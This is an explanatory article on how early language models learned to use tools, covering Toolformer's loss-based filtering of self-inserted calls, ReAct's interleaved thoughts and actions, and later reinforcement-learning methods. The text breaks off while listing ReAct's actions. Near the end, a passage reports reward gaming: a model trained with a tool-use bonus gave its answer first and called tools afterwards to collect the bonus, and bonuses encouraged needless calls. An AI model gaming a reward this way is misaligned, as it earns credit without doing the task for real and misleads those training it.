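# Toolformer and ReAct: how early language models used tools, and the assumption of a fixed tool set

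## What it means for a language model to use a tool

Toolformer and ReAct are two early methods for letting a language model use outside programs, such as a calculator or a search engine, while it writes. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022) showed a model a few worked examples in which written reasoning alternates with actions such as a Wikipedia search, and the model continued the pattern. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, February 2023) trained a model on text into which the model itself had inserted calls to tools. Both groups of researchers picked a handful of tools in advance, a restriction that later designs have gradually loosened.

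### Tokens, context and harness

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. (The vocabulary of LaMDA, a dialogue model that Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, built at Google, has 32,000 of them.) Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one:

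$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Software around the model picks a token, usually one of the more probable ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The model's context is all the text it can use when it produces the next token. This includes the user's question, any instructions and everything the model has written so far, and their combined length is limited. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay the same while people use the model.

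Schick and colleagues note that a model relying only on its weights has persistent trouble with recent events, exact arithmetic, languages with little written material and the passing of time. Making the model larger helps with some of these, but not with facts that change after training ends. Thoppilan and colleagues give the age of the tennis player Rafael Nadal as an example.

A tool is a program separate from the model that fills such a gap by taking an input, doing something and returning a result. *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023), a survey that shares several authors with Toolformer, describes tool use as calling external modules, such as a code interpreter. "Calling" is slightly misleading, because the model can only produce tokens. A tool call is a piece of the model's output that names a tool and gives its input in a form that a program can read. This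 program, the harness, is ordinary software around the model that recognises tool calls, runs them and puts the results back into the context. In *Lecture 11* of a 2026 course on training language models, Lambert stresses that the model "never 'connects' to anything". It learns to write calls in the right format and to expect results in its context.

### One calculator call from start to finish

Schick and colleagues illustrate the whole exchange with a sentence reporting that 400 out of 1400 participants passed a test. The model must write the percentage next.

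1. The context ends just after the figure 400. The model gives a high probability to an opening square bracket, which in Toolformer marks the start of a tool call, and the software adds it to the text.
2. The model goes on, token by token, and writes `Calculator(400 / 1400)` followed by an arrow. Up to this point it has done nothing but produce text.
3. The harness has been watching for the arrow. When the arrow appears, the harness stops generating tokens, reads the name of the tool and passes the expression to a short Python script.
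4. The script does the division, rounds to two decimal places (this calculator always does) and returns 0.29.
5. The harness writes 0.29 into the text after the arrow, then adds the bracket that closes the call.
6. The model resumes. Its context now contains 0.29, which makes "29%" a very likely continuation, and the model writes it.

The division takes place only in step 4. Without a harness, the model would continue past the arrow and write its own number, which might be wrong. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an older calculator. The model was trained on worked solutions that contained marked-up sums, which during training were "all just tokens" like the rest. Software looked for well-formed sums only at test time, when it overwrote whatever came after the equals sign with the computed result. If a sum caused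 an error or took too long, the software skipped it and let the model fill in the number as usual.

Current systems work the same way, with more steps. The harness in Lambert's lecture is a loop of about a dozen lines of code that sends the conversation and a list of tools to the model. If the reply contains no tool call, the loop ends and the reply goes to the user. Otherwise, the harness runs each call, appends the results to the conversation and repeats the loop. In the weather example of OpenAI's *function calling* guide, the developer's application sends back the tool's description, the original question, the model's call and the tool's output. The model then answers with a sentence about the temperature in Paris. The application has to send all of this because the model has no other record of it.

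### Two ways to teach a model a behaviour

A model trained only on ordinary text will hardly ever write a tool call in the format that a particular harness requires. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *WebGPT* when they built a text-only web browser for a model to operate, because the model had not learned the format of valid commands. There are two common remedies.

One is to put exemplars in the prompt, meaning worked examples for the model to imitate. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced the model GPT-3, called this few-shot learning and used as many examples as the context would hold, typically 10 to 100. With no examples and only an instruction, the setting is "zero-shot". Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, give the usual recipe, in which the number of examples $k$ is often below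 ten:

$$\langle x_1 \cdot y_1 \rangle \,\|\, \langle x_2 \cdot y_2 \rangle \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, \langle x_k \cdot y_k \rangle \,\|\, x_{\text{test}}$$

Each $x_i$ is a question and each $y_i$ its answer, the double bars join pieces of text, and the new question comes last. The model then produces a likely continuation, which is an answer in the same style. Its weights do not change. Exemplars take little effort to write, and one model can serve many tasks with a different prompt for each. But they take up room in the context every time, and the results can depend on incidental details of how they are presented. In one earlier experiment with GPT-3, accuracy on a standard classification test ranged from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4% depending only on the order of the exemplars.

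The other remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Each text is a sequence of tokens, and training adjusts the weights to lower the loss,

$$-\sum_j \log p(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}),$$

a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that actually came next. If enough of the texts contain tool calls in sensible places, the model becomes likely to write such calls itself, with no examples in the context. The price is the data. Somebody or something has to produce thousands of good examples, and a change to the behaviour means more training, whereas a change to an exemplar takes effect with the next request. ReAct relies mainly on exemplars. Toolformer uses exemplars once, to produce training data, and then fine-tunes.

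Exemplars can also teach a model to write out intermediate steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a few sentences of reasoning between the question and the answer in each exemplar. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model given exemplars with only bare answers replied that the cafeteria had 27 apples. When the exemplars included reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. With eight such exemplars, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, or weights, set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Models much smaller than about 100 billion parameters did not improve. The method doesn't give the model new facts or a calculator. When Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions, they found that 46% were almost correct, with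 only minor slips such as an arithmetic error or one missing step.

### Three questions for any method

Anyone who wants a model to use tools has to settle three things, whatever the method.

- How does the model know which tools exist? The information can be in the weights, as a result of training, or in the context, as exemplars or a written description. There is no third place. The model also needs to know what input each tool accepts.
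- How does it decide when to call one? At almost any point in a text the model could start a call or carry on writing. With too few calls it goes on guessing at sums and dates, and with too many it wastes time and fills the context with useless results. Some designs remove the decision by making every output a call, or by allowing exactly one.
- How does the result affect what it writes next? The harness can place 0.29 in the context, but the model still has to turn it into "29%". With a search engine the job is harder, since the useful sentence may be buried in a page of other text, or missing, in which case the sensible next step is another search.

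Schick and colleagues wanted Toolformer to learn which tools to call, when to call them, what input to pass, and how to use the results.

### What came before, and what it cost

WebGPT, which OpenAI published in December 2021, was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by operating a text-only browser. The model could search with Bing, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. The harness treated any other output as an invalid action, so the model's only choice about when to use the browser was when to stop. After every command the model started again with a fresh context and a written summary, which was its only memory of the earlier steps. To train it, Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and about 21,500 judgements of which of two answers was better, nearly all of them for one set of questions from Reddit. Human judges preferred the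 best resulting model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

LaMDA followed in January 2022. It first drafted a reply, then checked the draft by writing queries to a calculator, a translator and a search system. The harness used the first word of each output to determine whether to send the text to the tools or to the user. It sent every query to all three tools and combined the results, so the model never had to choose between them. The calculator could process "135+7721", for example, while a tool that couldn't process a query returned an empty list. To teach the model to check its drafts, Thoppilan and colleagues had crowdworkers go through 40,000 turns of dialogue, looking up doubtful claims and rewriting the replies. They also collected another 9,000 turns labelled correct or incorrect.

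By May 2022, Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel at Google had found a way to use far fewer demonstrations. In *TALM* (2022), they fine-tuned models to write a tool's input followed by a set marker, at which point the harness ran the tool and appended the result. They started with 150 demonstrations for a set of factual questions and about 2,000 for a set of mathematical ones. The model then tried tool calls on further questions, and the software added the attempts that led to the right answer to the training data for the next round. On the factual questions, a model with 220 million parameters and a search tool beat one with 3 billion parameters and no tool. But the loop needs a large stock of questions with known answers for each task, and it teaches the model to use the tool for that task.

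PAL appeared in November 2022, a month after ReAct. It extends chain-of-thought prompting by having the model write its steps as a Python program, which an interpreter runs once, at the end. The interpreter's output is the answer and never returns to the model. Gao and colleagues note that an interpreter could run the program piece by piece and feed the results back, but they left this out for simplicity. Handing over the arithmetic still helped. When they replaced numbers in the GSM8K problems with much larger ones, the accuracy of chain-of-thought prompting with the same model fell from about 66% to under 25%, while PAL's fell from 72% to about 61%. PAL needs no training and only a few exemplars, generally three to six, but they form a fixed prompt for each benchmark, so whoever writes the prompt decides in advance to use Python for every question in that benchmark.

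These four systems therefore needed either a large amount of human annotation or a set-up made for a single task. Yao and colleagues objected mostly to the annotation. They contrast ReAct with WebGPT's "expensive human feedback", and their own prompts contain between one and six exemplars. Schick and colleagues wanted to avoid both, and they count ReAct among the methods that prompt a model for a specific task where the right tool is known beforehand. That seems fair as far as the prompts go, since Yao and colleagues wrote a separate set of exemplars for each benchmark. Toolformer also needs a few human-written examples, but these are written for each tool instead of each benchmark, and the user does not have to say which tool the model should use.

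## Toolformer: a model that learns tool calls from its own predictions

Schick and colleagues trained Toolformer to write tool calls, such as the calculator call that divided 400 by 1400. They started with ordinary web text that contained no tool calls and had a language model insert trial calls. They ran every call and kept those whose results made the next few words easier for the same model to predict. They then fine-tuned the model on the text with the calls they had kept, which produced Toolformer.

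The model was GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters, and the text was part of CCNet, a filtered collection of web pages. GPT-J wrote the trial calls, supplied the probabilities used to choose among them, and was then fine-tuned. Schick and colleagues didn't have people choose the calls, partly because of the cost and partly because people and models may find different things useful. A call that looks sensible to a person adds nothing if the model would have written the right word without it.

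### Writing and running the trial calls

For each tool, Schick and colleagues wrote a prompt containing an instruction, two to five examples and the text to annotate, $\mathbf{x}$. One example for the question-answering tool shows the sentence "Joe Biden was born in Scranton, Pennsylvania", then the same sentence with `[QA("Where was Joe Biden born?")]` inserted before "Scranton". GPT-J followed the pattern by copying $\mathbf{x}$ and inserting its own calls.

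Software controls where these calls go. At every position $i$ it looks up the probability that the model would write the opening bracket of a call:

$$p_i = p_M(\text{[} \mid P(\mathbf{x}), x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $p_M$ is the probability according to the model and $P(\mathbf{x})$ is the prompt. The method keeps up to five positions per text where $p_i$ exceeds 5%, and the model writes up to five different calls at each. The method discards calls that have no closing bracket. For the calculator and the translator, which Schick and colleagues tried on only a small part of the text, they removed the 5% minimum and allowed 20 positions with ten calls each. The software then runs all the calls and stores each result as text.

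Many trial calls are useless. For example, in a sentence about 85 patients, who made up 23% of a group, the model wrote `Calculator(85 / 23)`, which returned 3.70, a number unrelated to anything in the sentence.

### The loss filter

To find the useful calls, the software measures how well the model predicts the text that follows each one. It uses the ordinary training loss with a weight on each token:

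$$L_i(\mathbf{z}) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-i} w_t \,\big(-\log p_M(x_{i+t} \mid \mathbf{z}, x_{<i+t})\big)$$

The call belongs just before token $x_i$, $x_{<i+t}$ stands for all the tokens of the text before $x_{i+t}$, and $\mathbf{z}$ is some extra text that the model gets to see. The software computes this loss with three versions of $\mathbf{z}$: the call with its result, the call without a result, and nothing at all. If $e(c_i, r_i)$ is the written form of call $c_i$ with result $r_i$, and $\varepsilon$ stands for empty text, then

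$$L_i^+ = L_i(e(c_i, r_i))$$

$$L_i^- = \min\big(L_i(\varepsilon),\; L_i(e(c_i, \varepsilon))\big)$$

and the call survives if

$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \ge \tau_f.$$

The threshold $\tau_f$ is 1.0 by default and 0.5 for the calculator and the translator, which would otherwise have had too few examples.

$L_i^-$ takes a minimum because a call can help prediction even without its result. Writing `Calculator(400 / 1400)` already hints that a number is coming, and a call should not be kept for that hint alone. Toolformer puts $\mathbf{z}$ at the very beginning of the text rather than at position $i$ because GPT-J had not yet been trained on text with tool calls in the middle of sentences, so the interruption alone would have made its predictions worse.

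The weights fall off quickly:

$$w_t = \frac{\tilde{w}_t}{\sum_s \tilde{w}_s}, \qquad \tilde{w}_t = \max(0,\, 1 - 0.2t)$$

Before normalisation, the weights for the first five tokens after the call are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and all later tokens have a weight of zero. Dividing by their sum, 3, gives the first token a weight of 1/3, the second 4/15, and so on down to 1/15 for the fifth. Schick and colleagues chose these weights because they wanted calls to sit close to where the model needs the information.

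The following example uses the sentence about the 400 participants, with invented probabilities. "29" is a single token directly after the call, and each of the other tokens has the same probability in all three cases, so their losses cancel out.

| What the model sees | Probability of "29" | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No call | 0.02 | $-\ln(0.02)/3 = 1.304$ |
| Call without result | 0.03 | $-\ln(0.03)/3 = 1.169$ |
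| Call with result | 0.6 | $-\ln(0.6)/3 = 0.170$ |

The smaller of the first two contributions is 1.169, so the gain is 1.169 − 0.170 = 0.999. The call passes the calculator's threshold of 0.5 but would just fail the default of 1.0. If the comparison were only with making no call, the gain would be 1.134, which would pass both thresholds.

When the result changes only the first token's probability, the gain is a third of the natural logarithm of the ratio of that probability with the result to that without it. The default threshold requires the result to make the token about 20 times as probable ($e^3 \approx 20.1$), and the calculator's threshold about 4.5 times. A token that already had a probability above 5% cannot become 20 times as probable, so the filter mostly keeps calls at points where the model gave the next token a low probability. Later tokens have less weight. If "29" were the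 fourth token after the call, its weight would be 2/15 and the gain only 0.40, below both thresholds.

The filter works fairly well but makes mistakes. A Wikipedia search that identified the builder of a church window commemorating the Battle of Flodden scored 5.49, and a question about the length of the Nile scored 2.08. The division of 85 by 23 scored −0.02. But a search for "Fast train success", prompted by an advertising slogan, returned an irrelevant pop single and still scored 0.92. A calendar call before the words "Easter Egg Hunt" returned a date in April, which Schick and colleagues count as useful, but scored only 0.33. They suggest that a few bad calls in the training data may help, because they make the model less likely to follow every result blindly.

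### Fine-tuning and the five tools

The software inserts each surviving call and its result into the original text at position $i$:

$$\mathbf{x}^* = x_1, \dots, x_{i-1},\; e(c_i, r_i),\; x_i, \dots, x_n$$

The method merges the calls for all the tools and discards texts in which no call survived. It then fine-tunes the model on the remaining texts with the ordinary language-modeling loss. The fine-tuning was fairly small, with up to 25,000 examples per tool and at most 2,000 training steps on eight graphics processors. Apart from the added calls, the web pages are unchanged, so the model should keep its general abilities.

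After this, Toolformer writes calls without the prompts, and the harness pauses at the arrow to run each one, as in the calculator example. Toolformer's tool set was fixed in the sense that the tools' names and input formats were stored in the model's weights.

Schick and colleagues required only that a tool take and return text, and that they could write a few examples of its use. They chose five tools. The last column of the table gives the number of training texts that still contained calls to each tool after filtering at that tool's threshold.

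| Tool | How it works | Example input | Example result | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Atlas, a language model that looks up documents | Where was the Knights of Columbus founded? | New Haven, Connecticut | 18,526 |
| Wikipedia search | Finds short passages by matching words | Fishing Reel Types | A passage on spin fishing | 60,974 |
| Calculator | Does the four basic operations | 27 + 4 * 2 | 35 | 3,680 |
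| Calendar | Returns the current date | (none) | Today is Monday, January 30, 2023. | 20,587 |
| Translation | A model with 600 million parameters, from 200 languages into English | sûreté nucléaire | nuclear safety | 3,156 |

Some tools needed special treatment. For the calculator, Schick and colleagues searched for texts likely to contain arithmetic, such as those with three numbers close together where one can be calculated from the other two. The calendar had to return the date on which somebody wrote the page. The software took this from the web address, but only about 18% of pages had a date there. When annotating text with translation calls, GPT-J had the complete text in its prompt, so it could translate a phrase that came later in the sentence. A model writing new text cannot do that, so the researchers removed such calls.

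### Results

The experiments tested whether Toolformer would use the right tool without being told to. Each prompt described the task but gave no examples and didn't mention tools. Schick and colleagues compared Toolformer with plain GPT-J, a version of GPT-J fine-tuned on the same web text without calls, and Toolformer with calls disabled by setting the probability of the opening bracket to zero. They also compared it with two larger models, OPT (66 billion parameters) and the original GPT-3 (175 billion). All scores below are percentages of correct answers.

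| Benchmark | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls disabled | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, SQuAD part | 17.8 | 22.1 | 33.8 | 26.8 |
| LAMA, Google-RE part | 4.9 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 7.0 |
| LAMA, T-REx part | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| SVAMP | 5.2 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| MAWPS | 9.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| Web Questions | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
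| TriviaQA | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| MLQA, Spanish | 15.2 | 19.8 | 20.6 | 3.4 |
| MLQA, Arabic | 8.2 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| TempLAMA | 13.7 | 12.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 |
| Dateset | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

LAMA consists of short statements with a missing fact at the end. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on all three parts and used the question-answering tool for 98.1% of the statements. The researchers blocked the Wikipedia search for this test because the statements come from Wikipedia.

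The largest gains were in mathematics. On ASDiv, a set of school word problems, Toolformer scored 40.4 against 14.0 for GPT-3, and it used the calculator for 97.9% of the problems across the three mathematical benchmarks. GPT-J fine-tuned on text without calls scored 9.6 on ASDiv, and Toolformer with its calculator disabled scored 14.8. About 5 points of the improvement therefore came from training on worked sums and about 26 from using the calculator. The comparison with GPT-3 somewhat favors Toolformer, because this version of GPT-3 had no instruction tuning and no examples in its prompt.

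GPT-3 stayed ahead on all three question-answering benchmarks. This time the researchers disabled the question-answering tool, whose model had been trained on Natural Questions. Toolformer used the Wikipedia search for 99.3% of the questions. The search engine often returned passages that didn't fit the query, and Toolformer couldn't rephrase the query or look at further results.

In MLQA, the model reads an English paragraph and answers a question written in another language. Toolformer scored higher in all six languages with tool calls than with them disabled. But it still did worse than plain GPT-J in German, Chinese and Arabic, because fine-tuning on the web text had lowered performance in some languages by more than translation could raise it.

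Toolformer improved on both sets of questions about time, but it rarely used the calendar on one of them. Dateset contains questions such as what day of the week it was 30 days ago. Toolformer called the calendar for 54.8% of them, and the calendar accounts for the whole improvement. TempLAMA covers facts that change, such as a footballer's current club. Toolformer called the calendar for only 0.2% of these questions and mostly used the other two lookup tools.

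On nearly every benchmark, Toolformer used essentially one tool. It picked a suitable tool for each kind of question without any hint, which was new at the time, but the benchmarks barely test how well it chooses between tools within a task.

To check whether learning tool calls had damaged the model's ordinary writing, Schick and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better). Toolformer with calls disabled and the model fine-tuned without calls both scored 10.5 on held-out web text. On Wikipedia articles both scored 10.3, slightly worse than the original GPT-J's 9.9, so fine-tuning on web text did some harm there but adding the calls did no more. They could not measure perplexity with calls enabled, because the probability of each word would then depend on every call the model might have made before it.

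They also repeated the training with four smaller models from the GPT-2 family and three of the tools. Models with 124 and 355 million parameters did about equally well with and without tools, except that the Wikipedia search helped somewhat. The ability to make good use of tools appeared at about 775 million parameters. Larger models were better both at answering without tools and at using them, so the gap between their results with and without tools remained wide.

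### How often the model made calls

These scores depend on a change to how the harness picks tokens. Normally it would start a call only when the opening bracket was the most probable next token. Schick and colleagues started one whenever the bracket was among the $k$ most probable tokens, and set $k$ to 10. They also allowed at most one call per input so that the model couldn't get stuck in a loop of calls. They tried other values of $k$ on two benchmarks, with $k = 0$ meaning no calls.

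| $k$ | T-REx: inputs with a call | T-REx: score | Web Questions: inputs with a call | Web Questions: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 34.9 | 0% | 18.9 |
| 1 | 40.3% | 47.8 | 8.5% | 19.3 |
| 3 | 82.8% | 52.9 | 99.3% | 26.3 |
| 10 | 98.1% | 53.5 | 100% | 26.3 |

At $k = 1$ the model was fairly selective, calling tools mostly on the harder T-REx statements. The statements it completed without a call had a score of 44.3, well above the 34.9 for all statements when calls were disabled. At $k = 10$ it called a tool for almost every statement, and this selectivity disappeared. In the main experiments, much of the decision about when to call a tool therefore came from the setting of $k$, although Schick and colleagues present it as something Toolformer learns. The evidence that the model learned which tool to call, and with what input, is stronger.

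### Limits of the method

Toolformer cannot chain tools, or use one tool's result as the input to another. The best approach to TempLAMA would be to get the date from the calendar and then ask a question that includes it. But GPT-J wrote the calls for each tool separately, so the training data contain no such sequences, and Toolformer is limited to one call per input anyway. Generating the calls together might not have been enough, since the filter keeps a call only if its result helps predict the next few words of the text, and a date needed only for a later question usually would not.

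For similar reasons the model can't interact with a tool, for example by browsing search results or refining a query, as WebGPT could. Schick and colleagues also found that small changes in the wording of an input often affected whether the model made a call. The method needs a lot of text, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls. To address this, Schick and colleagues suggest running the procedure several times, as Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel had done with TALM. Finally, the filter applies the same threshold to every call, however much computation it takes. A calendar lookup takes almost none, while a question to Atlas means running another language model.

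### Training on the outcome of a task

Toolformer's scores are now mainly of historical interest. Luo, Gema and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, not much larger than GPT-J, in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (2025). It answered 77.5% of their TriviaQA questions correctly without tools, compared with 48.8% for Toolformer with a search engine. The comparison is rough because the scoring rules differ.

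The training signal has also changed. OpenAI reports in *introducing o3 and o4 mini* that it trained both models to use tools through reinforcement learning. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a general shift from imitating fixed patterns of tool use to improving performance on the final task. It calls reasoning with tools a baseline feature of advanced agents.

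In reinforcement learning, the model makes complete attempts at a task and each attempt receives a number, the reward. Training makes the tokens in good attempts more probable and those in bad attempts less so. A common method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group, then the attempt's tokens move in proportion to

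$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \eta}$$

where $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that one of four attempts earns 1 and the other three earn −1. The successful attempt then gets about 1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. If all four succeed or all four fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, used an older algorithm of the same kind to teach a model with 32 billion parameters to solve competition problems with a code interpreter. They first fine-tuned the model on solutions in which code replaced manual calculations. During reinforcement learning, the harness ran each piece of code as soon as the model finished it and returned the output or error message. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, with no separate reward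 for using the tool or for writing code that runs.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the original model solved 26.7% of the problems. Fine-tuning alone raised this to 40.9%. A text-only version, given its own fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, reached 40.0%. The full method reached 67.0% in fewer than half as many training steps as the text-only version. During its reinforcement learning, solutions became about 40% shorter and the model began to correct its own code after errors. Toolformer could hardly have learned to do this, because its training data never included a call that repaired the one before it.

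Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, left out the initial fine-tuning. They gave models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters 28,740 competition questions and a prompt asking them to mix reasoning with programs. With the same reward for correct answers, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% within the first 100 steps. The larger model solved 43.3% of the AIME problems, 14 percentage points more than after reinforcement learning without a tool. Like Toolformer, these models could make only one call per answer by default. Allowing a second call raised average accuracy by about 2 points but lengthened each training step from 237 to 288 seconds. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for code that failed to run didn't help, and Li and colleagues suspect that it pushed the model towards overly simple programs.

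Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, used a different kind of reward. Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SING*, group this work with ReTool and ToRL as learning from the outcomes of interaction, but the ToolRL reward ignores the outcome. It compares the model's tool calls with reference calls in the training data, giving credit for the right tool, the right argument names and the right values. Suppose the reference call asks for the weather in Paris in Celsius and the model asks for Fahrenheit. The model gets 1 point for the tool, 1 for the argument names and 1 of 2 for the values, or 3 out of 4 in all. A formula rescales this to a range from −3 to 3,

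$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \tfrac{3}{4} - 3 = 1.5,$$

and correct formatting adds another point.

Qian and colleagues could then compare imitation and reinforcement learning on the same 4,000 examples. On the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a broad test of tool calling, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 42.0% before training, 36.5% after fine-tuning to imitate the examples and 58.4% after reinforcement learning. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored about 44% after either kind of training, so the advantage of reinforcement learning seems to depend on the model.

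Luo and colleagues stayed closer to Toolformer. They described a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a translator to Llama 3 without examples of their use, had it answer questions from two training sets, and fine-tuned it on its own attempts, filtered by whether the final answer was correct. When they kept only correct attempts that used a tool, the model learned to use tools far too often. Its rate of tool calls on GSM8K problems rose from 7.2% to 75.2%, and its accuracy fell from 64.2% to 48.6%.

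Including correct attempts without tools worked better. Accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, was 35.3%, compared with 31.6% for the original model without tools. Results on the other three benchmarks changed by less than 2 points in either direction. A correct answer shows only that the tool call didn't prevent the model from getting the question right. Toolformer's filter also tests whether the model needed the call, and such a test seems to have been missing here. But Luo and colleagues tried a similar test, training on questions that the model got right with tools and wrong without them, and this barely improved on just describing the tools in the prompt.

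### Loss and reward as training signals

| Method | Calls that training encourages | What the training data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Calls whose results make the next five tokens much more probable | Any text |
| Luo and colleagues | All calls in attempts with a correct answer | Questions with answers |
| ToolRL | Calls that match the reference calls | Correct calls for each step |
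| ReTool and ToRL | All calls in attempts that turn out better than expected | Questions with checkable answers |

Rewarding the final answer can encourage a long chain of calls, because a search that only leads to a better search still contributes to the result. But it also rewards every other token in the attempt, including those in pointless calls. The loss filter scores each call separately, but only by how much it helps predict the next five tokens. Some recent work adds finer distinctions to the reward. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), for example, failed attempts receive more reward the closer they came to success, while successful ones get no such addition.

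The loss filter's great advantage is that it needs no answers. Li and colleagues had to discard proofs and questions with ambiguous answers before they could start. Tasks like changing a booking may have no single answer to compare with, so researchers now build simulated environments and check what the model has changed in them. *StateForge* (2026) describes rewards for the required changes and penalties for unintended ones, with no set sequence of calls. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) reports 30,395 verified examples covering 2,260 tool names. Training on them raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 52.4 to 88.2 on τ²-bench, a test based on simulated customer service. This approach takes much more engineering than downloading web pages. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the difficulty of checking what agents did is often what limits this kind of training.

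A reward for correct answers doesn't directly measure whether a call was necessary either, and adding a bonus for calls can encourage unnecessary or harmful ones. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studies models that can zoom in on images. A bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool made calls more frequent, including harmful ones on questions that the model could already answer. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model with a similar bonus often gave its answer first and called the tools afterwards, which earned the reward without helping it answer.

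*Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) has a remedy that resembles Toolformer's filter. It divides the attempts at a question into those that used the tool and those that did not, and rewards the difference in average accuracy:

$$r_{\text{nec}} = \max\big(0,\; \text{accuracy with the tool} - \text{accuracy without it}\big)$$

This is the same comparison as the one between $L^-$ and $L^+$, but it uses correct answers instead of probable words. Toolformer ignored the resources that calls use. *ARCHER* (2026) addresses this more directly by penalizing the model 0.2 for using a calculator when the reference solution doesn't need one.

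*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loss comparison to train a model to reason. The model writes a short thought before predicting a token of ordinary text. Its reward is how much higher the token's log probability is than the one assigned by a slowly updated copy of the model without the thought. A 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 30.3 to 36.0 on a set of math and science benchmarks, compared with 30.9 after ordinary training on the same text. The method resembles Toolformer's filter, with a thought in place of a tool call, but the reward is graded and the model keeps generating new thoughts as it improves. Toolformer's calls all came from GPT-J before it was fine-tuned.

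*Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the comparison to the choice of tools, without changing the model's weights. After the model answers a request, the software removes one tool's output from the context and measures how much less probable the same answer becomes. It then removes from the list any tools that make little difference over many requests of the same type. On a test with 15 tools, the shorter lists raised the accuracy of all eight models by 3.8 to 25 points. The method does not check whether the answer was right, so a tool can stay on the list because its output supported a wrong answer. Toolformer had some protection against this because the words it had to predict came from existing web pages rather than the model's own answers.

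## ReAct: reasoning and actions interleaved in a prompt

Toolformer could make only one call per input, so it could not follow up on an unhelpful result. ReAct, published four months earlier and named for "reasoning" and "acting", has the model write a thought, take an action, read the result and then write the next thought. Yao and colleagues prompted a model to do this with a few handwritten examples, without changing its weights.

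### Thoughts as actions

Yao and colleagues treat the model as an agent in an environment, which may be Wikipedia, a game or an online shop. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$ from its action space $\mathcal{A}$, the set of actions open to it. The choice depends on the context, which contains everything that has happened so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

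A policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ gives the probability of each action in that context. In ReAct the language model is the policy. Sometimes the right action follows from the context only after several steps of inference, and a model that goes straight from observations to actions has nowhere to write those steps down. ReAct therefore enlarges the action space:

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$$

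Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language, meaning any text the model could write. An action $\hat{a}_t$ from $\mathcal{L}$ is a thought. It has no effect on the environment and produces no observation, but it becomes part of the context:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

A search brings in new text from outside, and a command such as "take apple 1" changes the state of a game. A thought can only use what is already in the context or the weights. The model might use a thought to break a goal into steps, pick out the useful sentence on a page, recall where people usually keep soap, or change the plan after a failure.

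In the household game described below, a thought is a command that begins with "think:", and the harness returns "OK." So the model does see a reply there, but the reply gives it no new information.

Since the space of language, $\mathcal{L}$, is unlimited, an untrained system would have great difficulty finding useful thoughts by trial and error. So Yao and colleagues used the 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM, which could already write sensible English.

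### The prompt and one of its exemplars

HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. Yao and colleagues picked six of its training questions at random and wrote out a full solution to each. They wrote three for FEVER, a set of claims that the model must label as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. More exemplars did not improve the results. The model received only the question or claim, without the relevant passages, and could take three actions:

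- `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name, or five similar names if there is no such page.
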